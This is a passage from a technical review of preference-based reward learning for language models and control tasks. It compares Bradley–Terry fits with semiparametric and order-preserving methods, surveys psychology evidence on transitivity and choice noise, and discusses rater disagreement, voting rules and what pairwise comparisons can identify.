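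| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Separate reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the link was logistic, ZPG earned about 9 per cent more than Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah and about 1 per cent more on Hopper. With the linear link, Sign-SZPO earned more on both. ZPG still did reasonably well because inverting the wrong symmetric link gives the right sign, so it moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

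The wrong link explains only part of the drop from the logistic to the linear columns. The linear raters were also less sensitive to small differences, because their link's slope at zero was a third lower for HalfCheetah and a fifth lower for Hopper. Comparing methods within a column avoids this problem. The separate reward model performed badly with both links, so something other than the link was hurting its performance. These experiments barely tested Sign-SZPO's main weakness, the gap between majority preference and average reward, because the raters had a linear link and the robots' movements were mostly predictable.

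### Classifiers that preserve the ordering

A developer can also use a reward model without training a language model on it, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Applying an increasing transformation to the reward doesn't change which response is kept. Sun and colleagues therefore propose "order consistency" as the goal, meaning that the learned reward should rank any two responses as the true reward does.

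*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the same work, attributes the noise in the Bradley–Terry model to differences between raters, each of whom judges consistently but has a personal bias for or against each response. A developer who only needs to rank responses doesn't have to assume a distribution for these biases.

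One alternative to fitting a Bradley–Terry model splits each comparison into two examples, labeling the chosen response "win" and the other "loss". An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from each response's embedding alone, and the log-odds of a win serve as the reward. Because the classifier takes one response at a time, developers can use methods such as decision trees as well as neural networks.

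With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible classifier estimates each response's win rate against the opponents it faced. If a developer draws both responses to each prompt independently from the same language model, these win rates rank the responses correctly by reward under any common link, as a Bradley–Terry fit does.

The order can be wrong when responses face different opponents. In the earlier four-response example, A had a reward of 2 and raters compared it only with C, while they compared B only with the weaker D. The Bradley–Terry fit wrongly ranked B first if B's reward was above about 1.82. The classifier would make this mistake if B's reward was between 1 and 2, because it gives no extra credit for beating a stronger opponent.

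Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a learned model orders responses correctly. The bound holds only if the model agrees with raters more than 85 per cent of the time, which is impossible when raters make errors on more than 15 per cent of pairs.

### The 12,000 experimental runs

Sun and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry neural network with two classifiers, one using the same kind of network and the other using decision trees. They varied the following conditions, running each combination with five random seeds:

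- six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning
- two Anthropic datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness
- three ways of selecting the responses to compare
- six noise levels, with error rates from about 5 to 38 per cent
- four dataset sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons

The simulated choices came from an existing reward model, which was treated as the true reward. In the final test, each learned reward selected its highest-scoring response out of 500, and the existing reward model then scored that response.

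The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model across dataset sizes. Label noise had the clearest effect on the comparison. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but its performance dropped faster than the classifiers' as errors became more common.

The simulated raters chose the better response with a probability given by the logistic function, so the Bradley–Terry model had the right link in every run. The results therefore don't show that classifiers work better when the link is wrong. The classifiers' advantage must come from how they learn from limited, noisy data. Picking the best of 500 responses tests only the ordering, so the experiments also can't show whether either method recovered the gaps between rewards.

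In Sun and colleagues' experiments, comparing responses to different prompts improved the learned rewards, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. When the researchers instead paired the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, comparisons across prompts helped less, although they did no clear harm. The simulated rater could make these comparisons easily because it scored every response on one scale, whereas a person would have to decide, for example, whether an answer about taxes is better than a poem.

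### What each method needs identified

| Method | What the choices must identify | What the developer gives up if Bradley–Terry is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Semiparametric preference optimization | Reward gaps within prompts, up to one shared unit | The unit of reward, and some reliability in training |
| Sign-SZPO | Which of two similar models has the higher average reward | The size of the difference, and some reward in the HalfCheetah test |
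| Order-preserving classifier | The order of responses to each prompt | The gaps between rewards, and some performance when labels are accurate |

The classifier's scores have a different meaning from Bradley–Terry rewards, though the two may look similar. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, the link is logistic, and raters compare every pair equally often. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the gaps of 1 and 2 exactly. The classifier gives gaps of 1.37 and 2.70, which would change if raters compared some pairs more often, even if the rewards stayed the same.

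The methods also need different data. A developer can apply Kallus's methods or the classifier to an existing dataset, but Sign-SZPO needs new comparisons at every update because it compares the current model with a slightly altered copy. However, Kallus's methods need data rich enough to link gaps of different sizes, which Sign-SZPO doesn't need because it never compares the sizes of gaps.

These methods all still need a common link. If the noise differs from pair to pair, even the classifier can get the order wrong, because it relies on average win rates. For noise assumed only to have a median of zero, Kallus suggests training the model to match the direction of as many choices as possible, using a smoothed version of Manski's estimator. The resulting model would maximize some reward that orders responses correctly within each prompt, but the gaps between rewards could be wrong, so a different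 model might earn more of the true reward.

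## Which assumptions human raters satisfy

People's choices usually follow a stable ordering, although psychologists have produced cycles with specially designed options. There is much weaker evidence for a common link, meaning a single function that converts reward differences into choice probabilities for every pair. Similar options are easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so the same difference in reward can produce quite different choice probabilities. This rules out the Bradley–Terry model, and any other model with a common link, as an exact description of a single rater. Pooling raters with different tastes can also produce choices that reverse the order of the average rewards, even if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model.

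Most of the evidence comes from gambles and simple shapes, which experimenters can show to the same person many times.

### How often people change their choices

Choices reveal more than an ordering only if they are noisy. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several studies in which people chose twice between gambles with about the same average payoff but different risks. People changed their choice in about 25 per cent of pairs. In a 2001 experiment by John Hey, 53 people faced the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. They changed 11 per cent of their answers between the first two sessions and 9 per cent between the last two, and only one person gave the same answers in all of the last three. Hey did not let people say they were indifferent, so some of these changes may reflect indifference.

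A change rate alone is weak evidence about the link. Someone who chooses an option with probability p changes between two independent choices with probability 2p(1 − p). A rate of 25 per cent could come from a person who picks the better gamble 85 per cent of the time in every pair, or from one who is certain about half the pairs and flips a coin on the rest.

Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiment shows the link more clearly because it varied the size of the prize. As the prize rose, people accepted a gamble more often, along a smooth S-shaped curve. Rieskamp and colleagues compare this curve to those psychologists find when people judge loudness or weight. A common link is most plausible in experiments like this one, where the options differ in only one respect.

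### A stable ordering

If the noise has a median of zero, choices must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles in the majority choices. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who would break this rule because they ignore small differences. For example, a rater might prefer the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is more than one point more accurate. If three answers have accuracy scores of 7, 8 and 9 and lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, this rater prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

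Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each card stated the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices suggested a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

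One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in each neighbouring pair 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the students who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, of whom there were 15, and designed new applicants around their thresholds. About 31 per cent of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20 per cent he expected from noisy but transitive choosers. None of the students realized that their preferences were intransitive, and one who was shown the cycles attributed them to a mistake.

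Tversky wanted to know whether reliable preference cycles were possible, not how common they are. How often they appeared depended heavily on the design of the experiment. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the differences in the chance of winning were twice as large. Several earlier experiments without such a design had found no significant violations of transitivity.

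Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that even these cycles need not show intransitive preferences. A person whose ranking changes between occasions can choose A over B, B over C and C over A most of the time, even if the ranking is transitive on every occasion. Majority votes can cycle in the same way when every voter's ranking is transitive. In their example, a professor always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day.

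They therefore test a different condition. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, that person must also rank A above C. The probability of holding both of the first two preferences at once is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

The triangle inequality here restricts choice probabilities, not the noise distances discussed earlier. If A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time, whereas weak stochastic transitivity would allow 70 per cent. But the triangle inequality allows a cycle in which each option beats the next two-thirds of the time, which weak stochastic transitivity forbids. For up to five options, choices satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options exactly when some mixture of strict rankings can produce them.

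Only one of Tversky's eight students violated these inequalities significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also cite Iverson and Falmagne's 1985 reanalysis of Tversky's original test. The standard chi-square distribution does not apply to a hypothesis made up of inequalities, and with the correct distribution only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out models in which a person's ranking changes.

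They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in three sets of gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only 2 of the 54 datasets violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce up to about three. In simulations, the test detected 77 per cent of randomly chosen violations, so low power probably doesn't explain why so few datasets showed violations.

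This is good evidence that people have a consistent ranking at any given moment. But for a reward to fit, a rater's majority choices over time must also form an ordering, and a mixture of rankings doesn't guarantee that. If a rater alternates between three rankings that produce a majority cycle, no reward with median-zero noise fits their choices.

Later work has not ended the dispute. *Risky decision making* (2016) agrees that earlier claims of intransitivity did not properly allow for changing preferences and response errors. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that cycles can be the most common pattern of choices among specially designed lotteries, even after they considered such explanations. Their design relies on "more likely to pay more" not being transitive. For example, suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays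 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. In independent draws, the first pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9.

A developer can reasonably assume a stable ordering for most pairs of responses. I would be warier of a dataset made by improving an answer in many small steps, each adding a little accuracy and length, because this resembles Tversky's design.

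### Similar options are easier to compare

A common link also requires strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two win rates. Rieskamp and colleagues report that 25 per cent of triples violated this condition in a 1961 study of gambles for money, and 26 per cent in a 1962 study of gambles for cigarettes. They also report violations in 46 per cent of triples in a 1971 study that asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour.

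Sampling error probably accounts for some of these violations. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and judges each pair 20 times would still appear to violate the condition about 13 per cent of the time. The figure would be higher if the rewards were closer together.

Experiments that predict where the violations will occur are more convincing, such as the rectangle experiment by Tversky and Russo described earlier. Its question had a correct answer, so differences in taste cannot explain why people did better with similar shapes. A 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon describe, used the same idea with lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one for each of 21 students until the student chose each equally often, then compared both with lotteries that were clearly better or clearly worse than the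 safe one.

| Comparison | Win rate, similar pair | Win rate, dissimilar pair | Log-odds, similar pair | Log-odds, dissimilar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle over each of two equal ones | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Better lottery over the safe and risky ones | 0.95 | 0.78 | 2.94 | 1.27 |
| Safe and risky lotteries over a worse one | 0.96 | 0.67 | 3.18 | 0.71 |

If all pairs shared the same link function, the two win rates in each row would be equal. Instead, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap 2.3 to 4.5 times as large for the similar pair as for the dissimilar one. These results are also inconsistent with simple scalability, a weaker model that doesn't require win rates to depend only on the difference in rewards.

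Similarity may matter because people pay more attention to the attributes on which options differ. If two jobs pay about the same, the difference in commuting time stands out. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) builds a theory on two principles: for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share features, and when one is closer to being better in every respect. Measures based on these principles predicted errors and inconsistency in binary choice experiments.

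The moderate version of the condition, which sets the minimum at the smaller win rate instead of the larger, usually holds. A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues found that choices often satisfied the weak and moderate conditions, with a few exceptions, and frequently violated the strong one. One exception, from the same group, involved three gambles that offered a 29 per cent chance of $3 (A), a 5 per cent chance of $17.50 (B) and a 9 per cent chance of $9.70 (C). People preferred A to B 59 per cent of the time and B to C 72 per cent of the time, but A to C only 51 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 79 per cent for A over C. Rieskamp and colleagues obtained these percentages by converting ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble, so the figures are weaker evidence than counts of choices.

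A developer could run the rectangle test on language-model responses. It requires two answers that split the votes evenly and a third that closely resembles only one of them, such as an edited copy. If the effect were as large as in the rectangle experiment, comparing the third answer with each of the first two about 85 times would usually reveal it. Showing that the first two are nearly tied would take more judgments.

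### Tests that combine a link with a theory of utility

Some experiments reject only the combination of a common link and another assumption. For example, in a well-known 1998 experiment, Loomes and Sugden tested expected utility, the theory that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Ryan explains that they tested this theory together with a common link.

Suppose someone chooses between lotteries A and B, and the chosen lottery is played with probability one quarter. Otherwise the person receives a consolation prize, which is the same for both choices. Under expected utility, the consolation prize cancels, so the difference in value between the two choices is a quarter of the difference between A and B. Under a common link, the choice probability depends only on that difference, so changing the consolation prize should not affect how often people choose A.

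The data firmly rejected this prediction. It may have failed because noise differs from pair to pair, or because people do not value lotteries by averaging utilities, in which case the consolation prize need not cancel. The experiment alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

Ryan proposes a way to distinguish failures of expected utility from failures of the common link. Under expected utility, a coin flip between A and B has a value exactly halfway between theirs, so a common link implies that the person chooses A over the coin flip as often as the coin flip over B. With unequal chances, the person must choose A over a mixture that is mostly A as often as they choose the mixture with those chances swapped over B. If choices pass this test but still depend on the consolation prize, expected utility is the assumption that fails. If choices fail the test, the failure can be attributed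 to the common link only with separate evidence that expected utility holds.

Asking people how strongly they prefer something raises a similar problem. Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean asked people how much they would pay to play their preferred gamble instead of another. Each gamble gave an equal chance of two amounts. People offered an average of $44 to play for $74 or $100 instead of $8 or $100, but only $24 to play for $6 or $74 instead of $6 or $8. In both cases, the preferred gamble replaces $8 with $74. The results are inconsistent with assuming both that a gamble's utility is a simple average of the values of its outcomes and that stated strength of preference rises with the difference in utility, though either assumption could still be true on its own.

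### The shape of the link

If pairs do not share a link function, there is no single curve to test. At best, the logistic function could describe a group of pairs that are equally easy to compare.

Even within such a group, the classic experiments contain too few choices to identify the shape of the link. Tversky's 20 choices per pair give a standard error of about 10 percentage points for a probability of 0.73. Telling a logistic link from a normal one on three evenly spaced responses takes thousands of choices per pair, as calculated earlier. The S-shaped curve in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment fits both links and many others. Researchers therefore usually choose the logistic link because it is convenient, rather than because of evidence about people.

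### Preference data for language models

Preference datasets contain far more pairs than psychology experiments but far fewer judgments per pair. Xiao and colleagues note that usually at most one person labels each comparison. Such a dataset doesn't reveal the choice probability for any pair, so nobody can estimate a link function from it without assuming that different pairs are alike.

Calibration and rater agreement provide only limited evidence that raters satisfy a model's assumptions. If a reward model predicts a probability of 0.75 for a large group of pairs, and the predicted winner wins 75 per cent of them, the model is well calibrated on that group. But the true probability could be 0.75 for every pair, or 0.5 for half of them and 1 for the rest. A second independent judgment of each pair would help distinguish these cases, because the two judgments would agree 62.5 per cent of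 the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. Raters may also agree more often when a reward model assigns the responses very different scores, but almost any increasing link predicts this.

Counting cycles is also misleading. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge each pair once among three items with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their choices will form a cycle by chance about 13 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, the number of cycles was a poor predictor of how well a mixture of transitive rankings fitted the data.

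The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any triangle multiply to 1, so

P(A over B)·P(B over C)·P(C over A) = P(B over A)·P(C over B)·P(A over C).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two possible cycles are therefore equally likely, whatever the rewards. A developer could test this by collecting many triples, each with an original answer, a lightly edited copy and an answer written from scratch, and getting one independent judgment per pair. With the probabilities from the pony example, about 21 per cent of triples would be cyclic, and 97 per cent of those cycles would go in the same direction, instead of about half. A hundred triples would usually be enough to detect an imbalance this large, but they would not show whether it came from each rater's noise or from differences between raters.

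The chatbot leaderboards described earlier have many more votes per pair, but each pair is two language models, not two responses. The votes also come from many people and prompts, so the misfits found by Makur and Singh and by Tang and colleagues do not show that any individual rater lacks a common link.

A developer can ask a language model to judge the same pair thousands of times, but the resulting link describes that model, not human raters. The link also depends on the sampling temperature, which the developer sets. If the model answers with a single token, A or B, the log-odds of its choice equal the difference between the two tokens' scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. This formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but the token scores depend on both responses together, so their difference may not equal a difference between separate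 rewards for the two responses.

The simulated raters in the experiments by Kallus and by Sun and colleagues provide no evidence about people's links, because the researchers chose the simulated raters' link.

### When raters want different things

The noise discussed so far comes from one person's inconsistency. A pooled dataset also contains disagreement between people, which a reward model usually treats as more noise.

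Suppose every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For 60 per cent of raters, A's reward is 2 below B's, and for the other 40 per cent it is 4 above. The average difference is

0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = +0.4,

so A has the higher average reward. The majority group chooses A 11.9 per cent of the time and the minority group 98.2 per cent. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.119 + 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.464,

or 46 per cent of choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data puts A 0.14 below B, so even the order is wrong.

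This happens because the logistic function flattens as reward differences grow. Doubling a strong preference from 2 to 4 raises the choice probability only from 0.88 to 0.98, so the minority's stronger preference adds little to A's share of choices. If all the differences were a tenth as large, A would win 51 per cent of choices and the order of the average rewards would be right, because the logistic function is almost straight near zero. Smaller differences make choices noisier, so noisier raters can make it easier to recover that order.

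Pooling does less harm when raters agree about the rewards and differ only in how consistent they are. Suppose half the raters choose with probability σ(2t) when the reward difference is t, and the other half with probability σ(t/2). If both groups judge every pair equally often, the pooled probability still depends only on t. The pooled link is not logistic, because its log-odds are 1.11 at t = 1 and 1.79 at t = 2, whereas a logistic link's log-odds would double. But the same link applies to every pair, so a sufficiently rich dataset still identifies the rewards up to a positive affine transformation.

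Repeated judgments of the same pair can separate inconsistency within raters from disagreement between them. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i chooses A. Two independent judgments by the same rater differ with average probability 2·E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], and judgments by two different raters differ with probability 2·E[pᵢ]·(1 − E[pᵢ]). The second probability exceeds the first by twice the variance of pᵢ across raters. In the example, the two probabilities are 14 and 50 per cent. Neither can be estimated from a dataset with only one judgment per pair.

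Even if we knew every rater's choice probabilities, we could not determine the order of the average rewards. A probability of 0.982 fits both a reward difference of 4 with the usual noise and a difference of 2 with half the noise. If the second case held for the minority, the average difference would be −0.4 and B would have the higher average reward. Averaging rewards across people requires a common unit, which we cannot infer from their choices alone.

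### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues study a more general version of this problem. They define "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions, or the day of the week.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

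When raters have different rewards, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average rewards from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose every rater is perfectly consistent, with 60 per cent preferring B by 2 points and 40 per cent preferring A. A has the higher average reward if the minority prefers it by 4 points, but B does if the minority prefers A by only 2. Both populations make the same choices, so any algorithm must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

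A Bradley–Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons ranks responses by their average win rate, as an earlier section showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that when raters are consistent apart from the hidden context, this win rate equals the response's percentile among the available responses, calculated within each context and then averaged across contexts. A response that a rater considers disastrous therefore counts about the same as one the rater mildly dislikes, provided both are near the bottom of that rater's ranking.

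This isn't always a flaw. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But percentiles depend on which other responses are in the comparison, and raters who understand the system can exploit this. Under the Borda count, the equivalent voting rule, voters can sometimes help their favorite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they think it belongs.

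Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of omitting a known context from a reward model's training data. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without labels showing which instruction applied to each pair. They then tested each model on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers.

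| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness | Share of variation explained by the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from separate models that output a mean and a variance for each response. It gives the variance of the means as a share of total variance, so a lower figure suggests more hidden context. The figure fell sharply when the researchers combined the two halves, as it should. On its own, a low figure could also mean that raters were inconsistent, because the models use the same variance to represent inconsistency and hidden context.

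The researchers then scored responses by a very low quantile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean, which penalizes responses that look good under only one of the two instructions. This cut the share of harmful preferences from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent for a model that outputs a probability for each possible reward, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. For the model that outputs a mean and variance, the share fell from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent and accuracy fell by two points. These 2023 results show that modelling disagreement can be useful even when the choices don't fully identify it.

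### Bradley–Terry as a voting rule

Xiao and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model as a way of combining votes. Critics had pointed out that the fitted model may not rank the Condorcet winner first, even though a majority prefers that response to every other. Xiao and colleagues reply that this happens only with several labels per pair. With one label per pair, the fitted model ranks any response that wins all its comparisons first.

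The reason is that the fit matches each response's total wins. If raters judge every pair of n responses once, a response that wins every time has n − 1 wins, and no other response can have more than n − 2. Ranking by the number of opponents beaten is called the Copeland rule. When pairs have several labels each, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with the majority label before training, which gives the same guarantee.

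In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, but B beats C 90 per cent of the time. A fit to all the votes ranks B first, while a fit to majority labels ranks A first, because A has two wins, B has one and C has none.

The guarantee for single labels applies only to the winner in the recorded labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. If a different rater judges each pair once, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B wins both of its own with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The labels form a cycle 24 per cent of the time. A reward model that pools many similar triples will again learn the average win rates, which favor B. Taking a majority vote on each pair avoids this, but a 60 per cent majority needs about 65 raters per pair to show up in 95 per cent of samples.

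Majority labels also discard all information about the strength of preferences. In the example with reward differences of −2 and +4, a majority vote would favor B even more clearly, although A has the higher average reward. That is a mistake if the developer wants the response with the highest average reward, but not if they want the one that most people prefer.

Xiao and colleagues propose a fairness criterion called group preference matching, which concerns how often a trained model gives each response when subgroups of raters disagree. They prove that the standard method fails it. Meeting such a criterion requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, which a dataset of anonymous, pooled choices doesn't record.

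## Which uses of a reward need more than the ordering

A developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one only needs to know their order. Training a language model on the reward usually also requires the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and sometimes their absolute sizes. Even when people's choices determine these gaps, the resulting rewards may not be the right numbers to average.

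### What each use tolerates

A use of the reward tolerates a transformation if the transformed reward leads to the same result as the original.

| Use of the reward | Transformations it tolerates | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of several responses to a prompt | Any increasing transformation, which can differ between prompts | Order of the responses to each prompt |
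| Choose between gambles over responses to one prompt by their average reward | Positive affine | Ratios between the gaps for that prompt |
| Train a model with a fixed divergence budget | One positive multiple for all prompts, plus a constant for each prompt | Ratios between gaps, within and across prompts |
| Train a model with a fixed penalty on divergence | A constant for each prompt | Gaps in the same unit as the penalty |
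| Rank answers to different prompts | One increasing transformation shared by all prompts | Order of all the answers |
| Maximize the total reward of several raters | One positive multiple for all raters, plus a constant for each rater | Gaps in a unit common to all raters |

Choices between answers to the same prompt can't supply what the last two rows require, because they leave the constant added to each prompt's rewards undetermined and don't show how one rater's unit compares with another's.

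A correct ranking is enough for the use in the first row, but not for training with a penalty or a budget. Sun and colleagues treat it as enough for downstream optimisation in general.

### Training with a penalty or a budget

Suppose the original model writes A, B and C equally often. With a penalty of β per unit of divergence, the best model writes each response with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The table compares a fixed penalty of β = 1 with a fixed divergence budget of about 0.27, for four sets of rewards.

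| Rewards of A, B and C | Fixed penalty (%) | Fixed budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9, 24, 67 | 9, 24, 67 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 9, 24, 67 | 9, 24, 67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2, 12, 87 | 9, 24, 67 |
| 0, 1.8, 2 | 7, 42, 51 | 4, 42, 54 |

All four rows have the same ordering, so picking the best response would give C every time. Adding 5 to every reward changes neither model. Doubling the rewards has no effect under a fixed budget, but under a fixed penalty it makes the model favor C much more strongly. Moving B's reward close to C's changes both models. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, a model trained on 0, 1.8 and 2 with the fixed budget gets an average true reward of 1.50, compared with 1.58 for a model trained on the true rewards, although both are equally far from the original model.

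Many developers could set the penalty by trying several values of β and keeping the one that gives an acceptable amount of drift. The unit of the reward then no longer matters.

The gaps matter only while the budget is tight. In this example, a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, lets the model write C every time, so with a larger budget the ordering would be enough. Kallus rules out this case by assumption. He also proves that the error in the trained model's probabilities is at most a constant times the error in its scores, after allowing for a common scale and a constant per prompt. The proof assumes that the original model gives every response it can write at least some minimum probability.

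A developer could avoid rewards by training a model to win as many comparisons as possible, which requires only choice probabilities. However, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that maximizing the Bradley–Terry win probability is a different goal from maximizing average reward. For example, suppose one model always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 12 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but wins only 34 per cent of comparisons. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the developer can convert each probability back to a reward difference. Maximizing the average of these differences also maximizes average reward, but the conversion requires knowing the link.

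### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from comparisons that record only which response is better. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, although the first model is far more valuable.

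The theorem covers every set of models that the developer might be able to produce. If the developer could produce any model, the ordering would be enough, because the best model would give the best answer to every prompt. Trade-offs arise because training has limits, such as a shared divergence budget or shared parameters, so improving the answer to one prompt can mean a worse answer to another.

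The theorem also assumes that the data contain only verdicts, not choice probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum therefore argue separately against using the Bradley–Terry model to recover the gaps. Raters would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The choice frequencies would be nearly the same, but the second improvement matters far more.

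Two frequencies near 100 per cent can still differ, but the difference can be too small to measure. If the spelling correction wins 99 per cent of the time, its reward gap in the model is 4.6, and an improvement 500 times as important would need a gap of about 2,300. No feasible dataset could distinguish that from a gap of 20.

The problem is worse when the important error is hard to spot. Suppose raters choose the correctly spelled answer 99 per cent of the time but the safe medical advice only 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 4.6 and 1.4, so spelling counts for more in the reward than safety. If the original model writes both answers to each prompt equally often and β is 1, the trained model spells correctly 99 per cent of the time and gives the safe advice 80 per cent of the time. If the gaps reflected importance, say 0.5 for spelling and 10 for safety, it would spell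 correctly 62 per cent of the time and give the safe advice more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum also looked for these trade-offs in practice by tracking 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but for 27 per cent of the prompts the loss was higher at the end than at the start. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because noisy labels would have the same effect. DPO normally starts by giving both responses an equal chance of winning. If raters pick the better response 73 per cent of the time, even a perfect model will finish with a higher loss on the other 27 per cent of labels.

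### What noisy and perfect choices determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a general test of whether data are sufficient for a given use. It treats the data source as a function f of the reward, and the use as another function g. For instance, f might give all the choice probabilities, and g might give the best policy (rule for choosing actions). The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g.

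The paper applies this test to agents that act over many steps. Each step from one state to another earns a reward, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. The probability that a noisy rater prefers one trajectory to another is the logistic function of a known constant times the difference in their returns. The paper calls this Boltzmann noise. The table shows what remains unknown with unlimited data.

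| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | A constant added to every return, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Perfect choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, plus the unit of reward |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | At least as much as with lotteries |
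| Perfect comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the unit of reward and the rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, everything about the rewards for possible steps except their order and which are positive, zero or negative |

Noisy comparisons of trajectory segments also determine the zero of the reward scale, because a segment can be empty. An empty segment has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with it reveals that step's reward. Raters of language-model responses don't have this reference point, because nobody knows the reward of an empty answer in advance.

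The rewards for individual steps can change a great deal even when returns change only by the constant in the second row. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ equals k at every starting state, every return falls by k, so comparisons of whole trajectories stay the same.

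Noisy choices reveal more about returns than perfect ones, because how often a rater makes mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the returns. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 2. A perfect rater would make the same choices if the returns were 0, 1.8 and 2. A noisy rater would choose the middle trajectory over the lowest 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 86 per cent in the second.

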